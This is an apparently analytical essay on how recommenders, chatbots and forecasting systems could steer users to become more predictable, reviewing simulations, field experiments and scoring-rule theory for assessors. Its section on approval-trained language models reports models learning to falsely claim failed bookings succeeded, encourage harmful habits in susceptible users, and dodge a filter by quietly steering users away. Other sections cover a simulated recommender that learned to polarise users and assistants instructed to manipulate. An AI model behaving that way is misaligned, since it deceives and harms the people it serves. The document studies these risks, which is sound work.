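The easiest evidence to collect is the record of what each user saw. But a recommender designed only to please its users can still produce a suspicious record, such as one in which the app nearly always puts soup first although many customers like curry. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) shows this with a model in which users belong to a majority or a minority with different tastes. The recommender gets only a noisy signal of each user's taste and shows whatever is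 most likely to suit them.

Suppose 10 customers in 100 prefer curry and the rest prefer soup, and the app guesses a customer's preference correctly 80% of the time in both groups. It correctly flags 8 of the 10 curry lovers as preferring curry, but also flags 18 of the 90 soup lovers. Only 8 of the 26 flagged customers want curry, so the app pleases the most people by putting soup first for everyone. Haupt proves that when the errors are symmetric between the two groups, the minority's favourite never gets more than the minority's share of recommendations. With other kinds of error, it can get anything from nothing to twice that share.

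A narrow menu is therefore a reason to look further. One useful check is to give the app better information about its customers. In the example, curry would return to the top of some menus once the app guessed right more than 90% of the time. An app that hid curry to keep its customers regular would have much less reason to bring it back.

### Russell's claim about clicks

The best-known claim that existing systems steer people comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that the algorithms that select content on social media typically optimise for clicks or something similar, and that in doing so they will "learn to manipulate humans to make them more predictable in their clicking behaviour". He thinks this may be contributing to polarisation and extremism. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he adds that people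 with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably. The only support he cites for the claim in the paper is a 2019 *Wired* article he co-wrote.

The claim depends on several steps. The first, that a more predictable user clicks more, is sometimes true. Suppose Ana's app shows her a photo of one dish each morning, and she clicks if she wants that dish. If she wants soup on 60 days out of 100, an app that always shows soup gets 60 clicks. If the app has made her want soup on 90 days, it gets 90. In this example Ana always wants some dish, and the app only has to guess which.

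But users can also become predictable by losing interest. Someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable but gives the system no reward. The table compares the clicks a system gets with how well an honest forecaster would predict each click, as scored by the logarithmic rule.

| Chance that the user clicks | Clicks per 100 items shown | Forecaster's expected score (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
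| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | −0.325 |
| 50% | 50 | −0.693 |
| 90% | 90 | −0.325 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 |

A system may be rewarded for getting clicks or for predicting them accurately. Raising a user's chance of clicking from 10% to 50% gets five times as many clicks, but it also makes it as hard as possible to predict whether the user will click. Making clicks more likely serves both goals only above 50%. Below that, a system rewarded for accurate predictions would gain by boring people until they stopped clicking, which would leave a system rewarded for clicks with no reward. An assessor has to find out which goal the owner rewards before deciding what kind of interference to look for.

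The next step in the argument, that the system can change its users enough to make the change worthwhile, is doubtful for ordinary feeds. Changing what people want is slow and uncertain, while showing them what they already like gets clicks immediately. Any gain from steering could easily be too small to detect amid the day-to-day variation in clicks. Learning about something new can also look like a change of taste. Someone who discovers a new video channel may start clicking on every episode, and their clicks may become more regular perhaps only because they now know the channel exists.

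The system also has to look ahead. If training rewards only the next click, the system has no incentive to give up a click today for several next week, unless the company also selects between versions, as in Krueger's simulated news site. Reinforcement learning can train a system to maximise its total reward over a long series of actions, so the system can learn to make that trade. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) report in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that Facebook and other major platforms have begun to use reinforcement learning.

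Russell describes something that a capable, far-sighted system could have good reason to do, but he has not shown that current feeds do it.

### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard learning method would discover this kind of investment. Their simulated recommender recommends 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and is rewarded for clicks. Each user has some chance of clicking on an article from each source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. The recommender can't see these chances, only what the user has done so far.

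The researchers also built in a rule about polarisation. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, or the reverse, the user becomes more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. They based this loosely on studies finding that seeing a lot of content from the other side can make people more partisan.

They trained the recommender with Q-learning on five types of user. With left-wing users, it learned to do the following:

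1. In roughly the first quarter of the recommendations, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles to find out what the user liked.
2. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, although the user seldom clicked on them.
3. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles to a user who was now keener on them.

The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same three stages on types of user that were not in its training data. It showed centrists, whom the rule did not affect, what they liked. For the strong-left user, the second stage loses about 2 clicks, because each right-wing article has a 10% chance of a click instead of 40%. If the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles then reaches the 75% maximum, the last 15 recommendations gain about 5 clicks.

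This is good evidence that training can find and exploit a way to change users when one exists, but the simulation assumes that one does. The reward was for clicks, and Kasirzadeh and Evans did not measure predictability. A user who clicks 40% of the time is as hard to predict as one who clicks 60% of the time, so the strong-left user, who starts at 40%, becomes easier to predict on left-wing articles only once their chance of clicking passes 60%. For a "moderate left" user, who starts at 30%, it has to pass 70%. The recommender could therefore polarise both users a good deal and still leave them harder to predict than before.

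The polarising strategy earned only slightly more reward than a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third and then stuck to the source with the most clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept arriving at the polarising strategy when a safer one was nearly as good. Their worry is fair, but the result also suggests that an owner could forbid the strategy and lose little reward. The comparison is slightly imperfect, since random recommendations also polarise users a little.

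Their definition of "user tampering" is useful beyond the simulation. They imagine training the same system in a world where recommendations don't affect what users later prefer. If that system would make a different recommendation in some situation, the real one is tampering. An assessor can run this test in a simulator by switching off the effect of recommendations on users and training again. The test is much harder with real users, because nobody can switch off the effect.

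### Field experiments on feeds

Experiments on real feeds can at least show whether feeds change people. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different content, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues reduced how much 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. The users saw more from the other side, but the researchers found no measurable effect on polarisation or the other attitudes they measured. This is some evidence against the rule in Kasirzadeh and Evans'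 simulation that seeing the other side's articles makes people more partisan.

Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). This changed how warmly people felt towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

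*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and a colleague, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly gave users either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged, and some of their political opinions became more conservative. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, seemingly in part because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. An assessor who only turns an algorithm off and looks for a change could therefore miss an effect that persists without it.

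All four experiments measured attitudes, engagement or both, and none tested whether users became easier to predict. They show that the order of posts can sometimes influence people, which is weaker than Russell's claim. To test that claim, researchers would also have to compare how well the same forecaster predicts each group's clicks.

### Language models trained on approval

A language model can influence people more flexibly than a feed, because it writes what they read and can adapt it to each person. Experiments by Williams and Carroll show what may happen when developers reward such a model for users' approval.

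They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training. The model talked to users whom other language models simulated. Training then made responses like those with a thumbs-up more likely and responses like those with a thumbs-down less likely. The researchers repeated this until the ratings levelled off. They used four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for harmful habits, and the model learned to encourage them.
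- When users asked it to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, the model learned to claim success or to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
- When users asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view they seemed to hold.

In the experiment with 2% susceptible users, Williams and Carroll described most of the therapy users as independent and a few as gullible or too reliant on the chatbot. Only those few rewarded harmful encouragement. After training, the model could give opposite responses to two almost identical conversations that differed only in the description of the user's character. Other hints about the user could also change its response, even when the description didn't say the user was gullible.

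The attempted remedies were disappointing. In one, the researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour fell only a little, although the model did better on standard safety tests. In another, a second language model removed conversations it judged harmful before the first model trained on them. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

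Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often didn't detect the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on these tests. Its written reasoning didn't help much either, because it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. An assessor would do better to take conversations like those the model was trained on and repeat each one, changing only the clues about who the user is.

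These models learned to influence simulated users when doing so raised their reward, and in the smoking example they changed what the users did. However, they were rewarded for approval, not for accurate prediction, and Williams and Carroll admit that some of the simulated users were unrealistic. If a predictor could raise its score by making a few users more predictable, training might teach it to target those users, as it taught these models to target the susceptible 2%.

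### How far assistants can move people

Two experiments with real people partly make up for the limits of simulated users. In both, the researchers told the AI to influence people, so the results measure its ability to do so and don't show whether a system would try unprompted.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 participants imaginary decisions about money or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to one of three assistants, and then rated the options again. One assistant tried to help. Another had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of goal and a list of psychological tactics.

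In the emotional scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the plain manipulative assistant, 41.5% with the one given a list of tactics, and 12.8% with the helpful one. In the financial scenarios, the rate was about 60% with both manipulative assistants. The rate for the helpful assistant is 35.8% in the paper's abstract and 28.3% in its results section, but both figures are far below 60%. The list of tactics made little difference, so an owner who checks instructions only for named tricks such as guilt trips could miss a manipulative assistant.

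Most participants also thought the manipulative assistants were helpful. In the financial scenarios, 13.2% of those who talked to the plain version and 28.9% of those who talked to the version with tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked about one. This is manipulation by the hidden-influence standard. But the choices were imaginary, and people may resist more when they would lose real money.

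In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four larger experiments, with 18,978 conversations in all. People rated how far they agreed with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Champion debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

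Much of the advantage seems to come from how much the AI can write. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it, and the number of factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The total number of claims was a better predictor of a conversation's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether people thought their partner had made things up.

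The AI could also change what people did with real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

But the effects faded. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered about politics, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Persuasion by a predictor would therefore work best just before a choice or when repeated, so an assessor should look at the messages people receive at those times.

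Persuasion can also make people harder to predict. Of those who began by opposing a statement, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. A forecaster who knew only that they had started out opposed could predict whether they now supported it barely better than chance. A system trying to improve its forecasts would more often succeed by pushing people further in the direction they already lean. It would then seem agreeable, and the people it influenced might have little reason to complain.

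### Agreement in real conversations

That kind of agreement is common in the real conversations that worried Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could lead users to believe false things, or to hand over their moral judgements or decisions that ought to reflect their own values.

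Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. A moderate or severe risk of some type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The team also found signs that harm had already occurred. Signs of distorted beliefs, such as users acting on a conspiracy theory, appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of distorted actions, such as users regretting a message the AI had written, appeared in 0.018%. These may be underestimates, since people who later regret something often don't return to say so.

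Users usually brought a suspicion to the AI, asked it for confirmation, got it, and then built on the answer. The AI seldom invented the false belief itself. The conversations alone can't show how much the AI contributed, because there is no record of what the same people would have believed without it.

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Conversations with signs of distorted actions, where users often expressed regret, got a lower share. These results support part of what Williams and Carroll assumed about their simulated users. Training on raw approval could therefore reward a model for confirming users' mistakes.

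Developers usually train on more than raw user ratings, so the team also tested a preference model, which scores responses during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The team wrote 360 prompts meant to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgement and generated 32 responses to each. Choosing the responses that the preference model scored highest changed the share of disempowering ones very little. On these artificial prompts, the preference model mostly did not reward disempowerment as users' ratings had, but it did not discourage it either.

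The study is therefore evidence of an incentive to win approval, and of a few cases in which an AI probably influenced someone. It did not measure whether users became more predictable, though some may have in one narrow sense. In one group of conversations, users asked the AI to write romantic messages word for word, with emojis and instructions on when to send them, and apparently sent them almost unchanged. A system that writes a user's message can easily predict what the user will send. If its owner scored it on such predictions, it would score highest with users who had stopped writing for themselves.

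### Advice that gradually removes options

An adviser might narrow people's choices even if its training never rewarded doing so. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) explores this with simple simulations of an adviser that is honest, knows what its user values and tries to recommend the best option.

In the first, a simulated person picks at random among four options. One always gives a reward of 1, another gives 4 a quarter of the time, another gives 10 a tenth of the time, and the last gives 100 once in a hundred times. All four are worth 1 on average. An AI learns their values by watching the rewards, with more weight on recent ones. It should have no favourite, but random streaks in the rewards are enough to make it favour some options. Over ten runs, it rated the options best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, respectively.

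In the later simulations, how much the person valued each option could also change. When only random outside influences changed these values, the person kept choosing all four options about equally over 10,000 rounds. The researchers then added an adviser whose recommendations raised the value of the recommended option. This effect was only 1/200 the size of the random influence, but by the end the person was choosing a single option.

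Such a small nudge can matter because it keeps pushing in the same direction, while random changes largely cancel out. After 10,000 random steps up or down, a value is typically about 100 steps from where it started. If 10,000 nudges, each 1/200 the size of a step, all favour the same option, they add up to as much as 50 steps. There is also a feedback loop, in which the most valued option gets recommended, which makes it more valued still.

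The result depends heavily on that loop. Mitelut and colleagues assume that the person trusts the adviser and that each recommendation makes the option more valuable to them. The simulation leaves out boredom with an option, resentment of the advice and competing recommendations from friends. If advice tells people only which option is best and doesn't change how much they value it, the loop does not start. The simulated person also ends with more reward than they would without the adviser, but this is because the advice made the chosen option more valuable to them.

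An adviser that used only the person's original values still narrowed the choices, but less. A fixed limit on how far advice could change an option's value preserved the choices better, as expected, because it directly blocks the assumed effect.

Mitelut and colleagues also argue that advanced systems that try to satisfy people will come to make them more predictable, because simpler goals are easier to satisfy. Their simulation does not test this, since the adviser is not rewarded for accuracy and its influence over the person is assumed. The simulated person still becomes much easier to predict. With four equally likely choices, an honest forecaster's expected score is −ln 4, or about −1.386, and it rises to nearly 0 once only one option is left. An assessor who has found no incentive to steer should therefore still track how many different options each user chooses over time, and whether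 that number falls faster among people who follow the advice.

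## Looking for predictions that bring about the choices they announce

Hearing a forecast of what they will probably choose can change what people choose, even though the forecast, unlike advice, doesn't say which option is best. Suppose Ana's app leaves the menu and the prices alone and sends her a message each morning, such as "82% chance of soup today". She may take the number as a sign of what she likes, or just have soup on her mind at lunchtime. Researchers call such a prediction performative because it changes the outcome it predicts.

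Most work on scoring rules leaves out the possibility that a prediction influences the choice it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* points out that McCarthy, in 1956, explicitly assumed that the forecaster cannot influence the event. An app that sends its forecasts to its customers may violate that assumption.

### Why the best-scoring forecast is wrong

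Let *f*(*p*) be the chance that Ana orders soup after the app has told her that the chance is *p*. This is her response function. Suppose it is

*f*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*,

so that raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises the chance of soup by 5. A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it, which means that *f*(*p*) = *p*. Solving *p* = 0.3 + 0.5*p* gives *p* = 0.6. If the app announces 60%, Ana orders soup on 60% of days, just as she did before the messages began.

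A forecast is a fixed point only if it is correct once announced. This is stricter than the loose sense of a self-fulfilling prophecy, which LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines as a prophecy that makes itself more likely. A forecast of 80% makes soup more likely than a forecast of 60% does, but it only brings the chance up to 70%, so it is wrong.

Under the logarithmic rule, the app's expected score is *f*(*p*) ln *p* + (1 − *f*(*p*)) ln(1 − *p*). The forecast now affects both how the app is scored and how often Ana orders soup.

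| Forecast of soup | How often Ana orders soup | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | −0.693 |
| 60% (fixed point) | 60% | −0.673 |
| 70% | 65% | −0.653 |
| 82% | 71% | −0.638 |
| 90% | 75% | −0.655 |

The score is highest at a forecast of about 82%. That forecast is 11 points too high, and it leads Ana to eat soup 11 more times in 100 days.

Calculus shows why. At the highest score,

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*) · *p*(1 − *p*) · ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

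The left side is the error in the forecast, and *f*′ is the slope of the response function. For any forecast short of certainty, the right side is zero only if the slope is zero (a small change in the forecast has no effect on Ana) or the forecast is exactly 50%. Otherwise the app benefits from some exaggeration, because close to the fixed point a small exaggeration barely reduces the app's accuracy, while each extra point makes Ana noticeably more regular.

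If correcting a forecaster's forecasts makes its score worse, it was probably gaining from their effect on people. For example, an app might announce an 82% chance that Ana will order soup when she orders it 71% of the time. An assessor could correct this apparent overconfidence by lowering the forecast to 71%. If the forecast doesn't affect Ana's choice, the app's score will rise from −0.638 to −0.602. If she responds to the forecast, she will order soup only 65.5% of the time, and the score will fall to −0.651.

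People can also react against a forecast. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes Bob, who always does whatever a machine gives less than a 50% chance. His response function jumps at 50%, so there may be no correct forecast to show him. If his defiance faded gradually around 50%, a correct forecast would exist, because a continuous response function always has a fixed point. A predictor also has much less to gain when people defy its forecasts. If Ana's response were *f*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p*, the fixed point would still be 60%. The best forecast would be about 57.5%, but it would improve the score by less than 0.003 over forecasting 60%, compared with a gain of 0.035 when Ana is compliant.

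### Whether a better scoring rule would help

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) develop the general theory in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has the problem for some response functions, even when the forecast has only moderate influence and there is just one fixed point. Leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty, if response functions vary smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point.

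They also show that, for the logarithmic rule and two outcomes, the error is at most about 22 percentage points times the steepest slope of the response function. With a slope of 0.5, the maximum is 11 points, so Ana's example is the worst case. With the Brier score, the error in her example is larger. The app scores best by announcing that soup is certain, and Ana then orders soup 80% of the time.

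With two outcomes and a known limit on the slope, a scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes, but Oesterheld and colleagues show that this requires very uneven stakes. Such a rule might have to pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half, and training a model on it might do little to make the model accurate near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, so the remedy would fail if the restaurant added a third dish. The earlier *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a simple class of rules that avoids manipulation in a model with audits, but that model covers only two outcomes and particular kinds of response.

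Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts of five outcomes with randomly generated responses to see how large the errors might typically be. Errors of more than 5–10% were common. Nobody knows how closely random responses resemble those of real people, so we can't infer much about any actual app from these figures.

The training method matters more than the scoring rule. Suppose the owner starts with a forecast of 90% and each month replaces it with the share of days on which Ana ordered soup the month before. The forecasts go 90%, 75%, 67.5%, 63.75% and so on towards 60%. Like plain gradient descent, this procedure never rewards the app for changing Ana's behaviour. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that plain gradient descent also settles at a fixed point if it starts close enough to one and the forecast's influence is not too strong. Training that selects the forecast with the highest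 score, counting the forecast's effect on Ana, leads to 82% instead.

### When several forecasts would come true

An accurate forecast can still do harm if more than one forecast would have been accurate. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is

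*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Whichever of these the newspaper prints will be correct, and the difference to the bank is enormous.

Proper scoring rules favour outcomes that are closer to certain. Under the logarithmic rule, the forecasts of 10% and 90% each score −0.325, while the forecast of 60% scores −0.673. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-scoring fixed point never lies between others. In this example the two extremes tie. If the highest fixed point were 95%, it would score −0.199, and the predictor would score best, among honest forecasts, by accurately announcing a 95% chance of a run.

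Monthly retraining doesn't favour the more predictable outcome, but an arbitrary first forecast can still determine whether there is a run on the bank. The fixed point at 60% is unstable. If the first forecast is 61%, retraining pushes it up to 90%, and if it is 59%, down to 10%.

Every forecast at a fixed point passes a calibration check, so the assessor has to ask which other forecasts would also have come true if announced and why the system settled on this one.

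### The Predict-O-Matic dispute

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) dramatises the problem through an argument among the staff of a company that has built a powerful prediction machine. An intern worries that a question may have several answers, any of which would come true if the machine gave it, so the machine must somehow be choosing the future. A mathematician replies that training only moves the machine's answers closer to what has been observed. Training may settle on self-fulfilling answers, but it may equally keep cycling between answers. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where a trader can profit by causing events that the others didn't foresee. Demski meant the ending partly to suggest that none of them had got it right.

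One reply started a dispute about whether a machine has to know about itself before it can look for predictions that make themselves true. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that ordinary learning algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data. A stock analyst who thinks a company's shares are overvalued might realise that publishing this would make investors sell, and so look for a column that will still be true after people have read it. Maxwell argued that this search is an extra step, which a plain predictor has no reason to take. He offered $100 for a clear account of how such a predictor could go wrong anyway.

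Evan Hubinger objected that training favours simple models. He argued that a model that has to represent itself as part of the world would be simpler if it reused its own prediction machinery than if it stored a second copy, so it would come to recognise itself. Maxwell replied that a model doesn't automatically know how it works, just as people are not born knowing neuroscience, and the two did not settle the disagreement.

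Other commenters made the question less important by describing predictors that reach fixed points without any self-knowledge. Demski imagined someone who often asks the machine what he is going to do and tends to do it. His behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next forecasts make him more regular still. Vanessa Kosoy gave a mathematical version, which carries over to lunch as follows:

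1. The app believes that Ana has some fixed chance of ordering soup each day and that its messages have no effect.
2. Each day it announces one dish, picked at random according to its current estimate of that chance.
3. If it announces soup, she always orders soup. If it announces curry, she orders curry 99% of the time.

If the app announces soup on half the days, Ana orders soup on 50.5% of them. The app then raises its estimate and announces soup slightly more often, which raises her orders again. In the long run it announces soup practically every day and is right, although it still treats her choices as unaffected by its announcements. The only thing about Ana's tastes that favours soup is that 1% difference in how she responds.

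Lukas Finnveden attributed much of the disagreement to the kind of training, because training can favour self-fulfilling forecasts if the developers score the model on what happens after it publishes them. In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell accepted that repeated use can lead to a fixed point without self-awareness. He added that two predictors without self-knowledge could reach one together if each learned of the other's forecasts. An assessor can therefore check whether people's reactions to a system's forecasts enter its training data, without establishing what the system knows about itself.

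### Choosing after an AI has predicted the choice

These arguments assume that forecasts influence what people do. The largest recent test of this assumption with real money is *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), a preprint that reports four online studies with 1,305 participants. The studies used a version of Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick popularized in 1969.

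Each participant could take two boxes, A and B, or only Box B. Box A held $1. Participants were told that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted they would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. Their choice could not change the contents. Taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only Box B, but someone who trusts the AI may take only Box B, which philosophers call one-boxing, because they expect it to hold $3.

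In the control groups, a random device decided what was in Box B. The first study used a picker wheel as the device and represented the AI with a picture of a robot whose eyes followed the cursor. The second also tested whether contact with the system mattered, by having some participants answer eight questions from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, which ended by claiming to know what they would do. The third study used imaginary situations, each presented with no prediction, an AI's prediction or a human expert's prediction. In one, a company has predicted whether you will interview elsewhere and has already used that prediction to decide whether to make you an offer. You must then decide whether to accept another interview. The table gives the share of choices that were one-boxing or its equivalent.

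| Study | Participants | Random device or no prediction | AI prediction | Human expert's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Boxes | 200 | 26.0% | 41.0% | Not tested |
| 2. Boxes, no contact beforehand | 601 in both versions | 15.3% | 45.0% | Not tested |
| 2. Boxes, after contact | | 15.3% | 42.0% | Not tested |
| 3. Imaginary situations | 303 | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

Across the first two studies, the AI's supposed prediction multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). The chatbot added nothing to the effect of mentioning an AI. In the imaginary situations, human experts had a larger effect than the AI, so the effect is not limited to AI.

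Naito and Shirado calculate that one-boxing cut earnings by 10.7% to 42.9% compared with everyone taking both boxes, depending on whether Box B was full or empty. But about 18% of the control participants also gave up the dollar, so the AI accounts for a little over half of that loss.

No AI actually predicted the participants' choices. In the first study, the program put $3 in Box B for everyone in the AI group. The results therefore measure how people respond to being told that a prediction has been made. They don't provide a response function like Ana's, because participants chose without knowing the forecast. The announcement also made participants harder to predict. The expected score of a forecaster who knows only the rate of one-boxing falls from −0.428 when the rate is 15.3% to −0.688 when it is 45%. A system rewarded for accuracy would therefore have scored worse by telling people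 it had made a prediction.

In the fourth study, with 201 participants, the AI made predictions over five rounds. It always predicted one-boxing for half of the participants and two-boxing for the others, and everyone saw the result after each round. Overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy. However, the rise came from the group predicted to two-box, for whom Box B was always empty. Anyone in that group who took only Box B got nothing, and could learn from this to take both boxes without any belief in the AI. The study had no control group with a random device and an equally empty box, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. Faith in the prediction better explains why 30.6% of the group predicted to two-box were still one-boxing in the last round, twice the rate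 in the second study's control groups.

### Whether one-boxers lost any freedom

Many philosophers defend leaving the dollar on the table, though it looks like a mistake. If the predictor is good, people who take only Box B usually get $3 and people who take both boxes usually get $1, so taking only B is evidence that it is full. Philosophers who favor taking both reply that B is already full or empty, and that evidence about its contents is no reason to give up a dollar. Naito and Shirado don't call taking only B irrational.

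Even on the evidential view, one-boxing is better only if the predictor is accurate enough. If it is right with probability *r*, a one-boxer expects 3*r* dollars and a two-boxer expects 1 + 3(1 − *r*), so *r* must be more than two thirds. Participants in the AI groups of the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62–63% on average, which is below that threshold, and one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates. Belief in the AI therefore can't fully explain the one-boxing. Some one-boxers wrote that they had tried to outwit the AI by doing the opposite of what it would expect, so they were not deferring to its prediction. The title's claim that people consider fewer futures also goes beyond the data, since the studies recorded what people chose, not which possibilities they had considered.

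Both options stayed open, nobody threatened the participants, and they weighed what they had been told, but what they had been told was false. By Mele's standard, this counts against their autonomy, as the false "sold out" notice does in Ana's case. If a real predictor with a good record had filled the box, one-boxing would have been a defensible response to a true fact, and it would be hard to call the choice undermined. An assessor should therefore check what an app tells people about its accuracy as carefully as the forecasts.

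A true forecast can also interfere with a choice if it replaces the person's own reasons. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) argues that someone deciding what to do can move directly from reasons for an action to the belief that they will do it, without first weighing evidence of how likely they are to do it. "82% chance of soup today" is evidence of that kind, and it contains no information about the soup itself. If Ana orders soup because she now assumes she will, the forecast has replaced part of her own decision-making, even if it is accurate.

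The situation is different when someone acts on the forecast. In another of the imaginary situations, a phone company has picked customers for a cheaper plan because it expects them to use little data, and then offers everyone a free data coupon. This year's selection is final, so turning down the coupon gains a customer nothing except, on the evidential view, a sign that they were picked. But a real company would probably predict again next year, using this year's records. Customers would then have an ordinary reason to turn down free data, since it could get them the cheaper plan later.

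## Looking for economic pressure on the choice

Whoever controls prices, pay, credit or access can make people more predictable without hiding anything from them. If curry costs enough, Ana will nearly always order soup, and she will know why. But a price can make her more predictable while leaving her better off, and an operator who sets a separate price for each person may only be trying to make more money.

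### A surcharge and a discount

Economists often use a logit model for choices like Ana's. Each dish has an average value to her in dollars, less its price, and random daily variation in her tastes decides which dish she picks. If one dollar equals one unit of log-odds, then

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b*,

where *p* is the chance that she orders soup, and *a* and *b* are the average net values of soup and curry. At 60% soup, the difference is ln 1.5, or 0.41. At 90% it is ln 9, or 2.20. To move her from 60% to 90%, the app has to widen the gap by $1.79, either by adding that much to the price of curry or by taking it off the soup. The fifty-cent surcharge in the earlier examples would only bring this Ana to 71%. It would need a customer about 3.6 times as sensitive to price.

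The usual measure of how a price affects someone is expected surplus, the average value of what they pick minus what they pay. In this model it is ln(*e*<sup>*a*</sup> + *e*<sup>*b*</sup>) plus a constant. With *a* = 0.41 and *b* = 0, it starts at ln 2.5 = 0.92.

- The surcharge lowers *b* to −1.79. The surplus falls to ln(1.5 + 1/6) = 0.51, so Ana loses about $0.41 per lunch.
- The discount raises *a* to 2.20. The surplus rises to ln(9 + 1) = 2.30, so she gains about $1.39 per lunch.

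Over 100 lunches, Ana pays the surcharge 10 times, about $18 in all. On another 30 days she has soup to avoid the surcharge when she would otherwise have had curry, and she loses enjoyment worth about $23 to her. An assessor who counts only the surcharges people paid will miss this second loss, which is more than half of the total.

The table adds a case in which the app raises both prices. It assumes that Ana always buys lunch and that both dishes are otherwise equally profitable.

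| Change | Soup orders | Forecaster's expected score | Effect on Ana per lunch | Effect on app's revenue per lunch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | −0.673 | 0 | 0 |
| $1.79 surcharge on curry | 90% | −0.325 | −$0.41 | +$0.18 |
| $1.79 discount on soup | 90% | −0.325 | +$1.39 | −$1.61 |
| Both dishes up $1.79 | 60% | −0.673 | −$1.79 | +$1.79 |

Accuracy alone cannot identify pressure, because it is the same with the surcharge as with the discount. Ana's order depends on the gap between the prices, while the price level determines who pays for that gap. Raising both prices costs her the most and makes her no more predictable.

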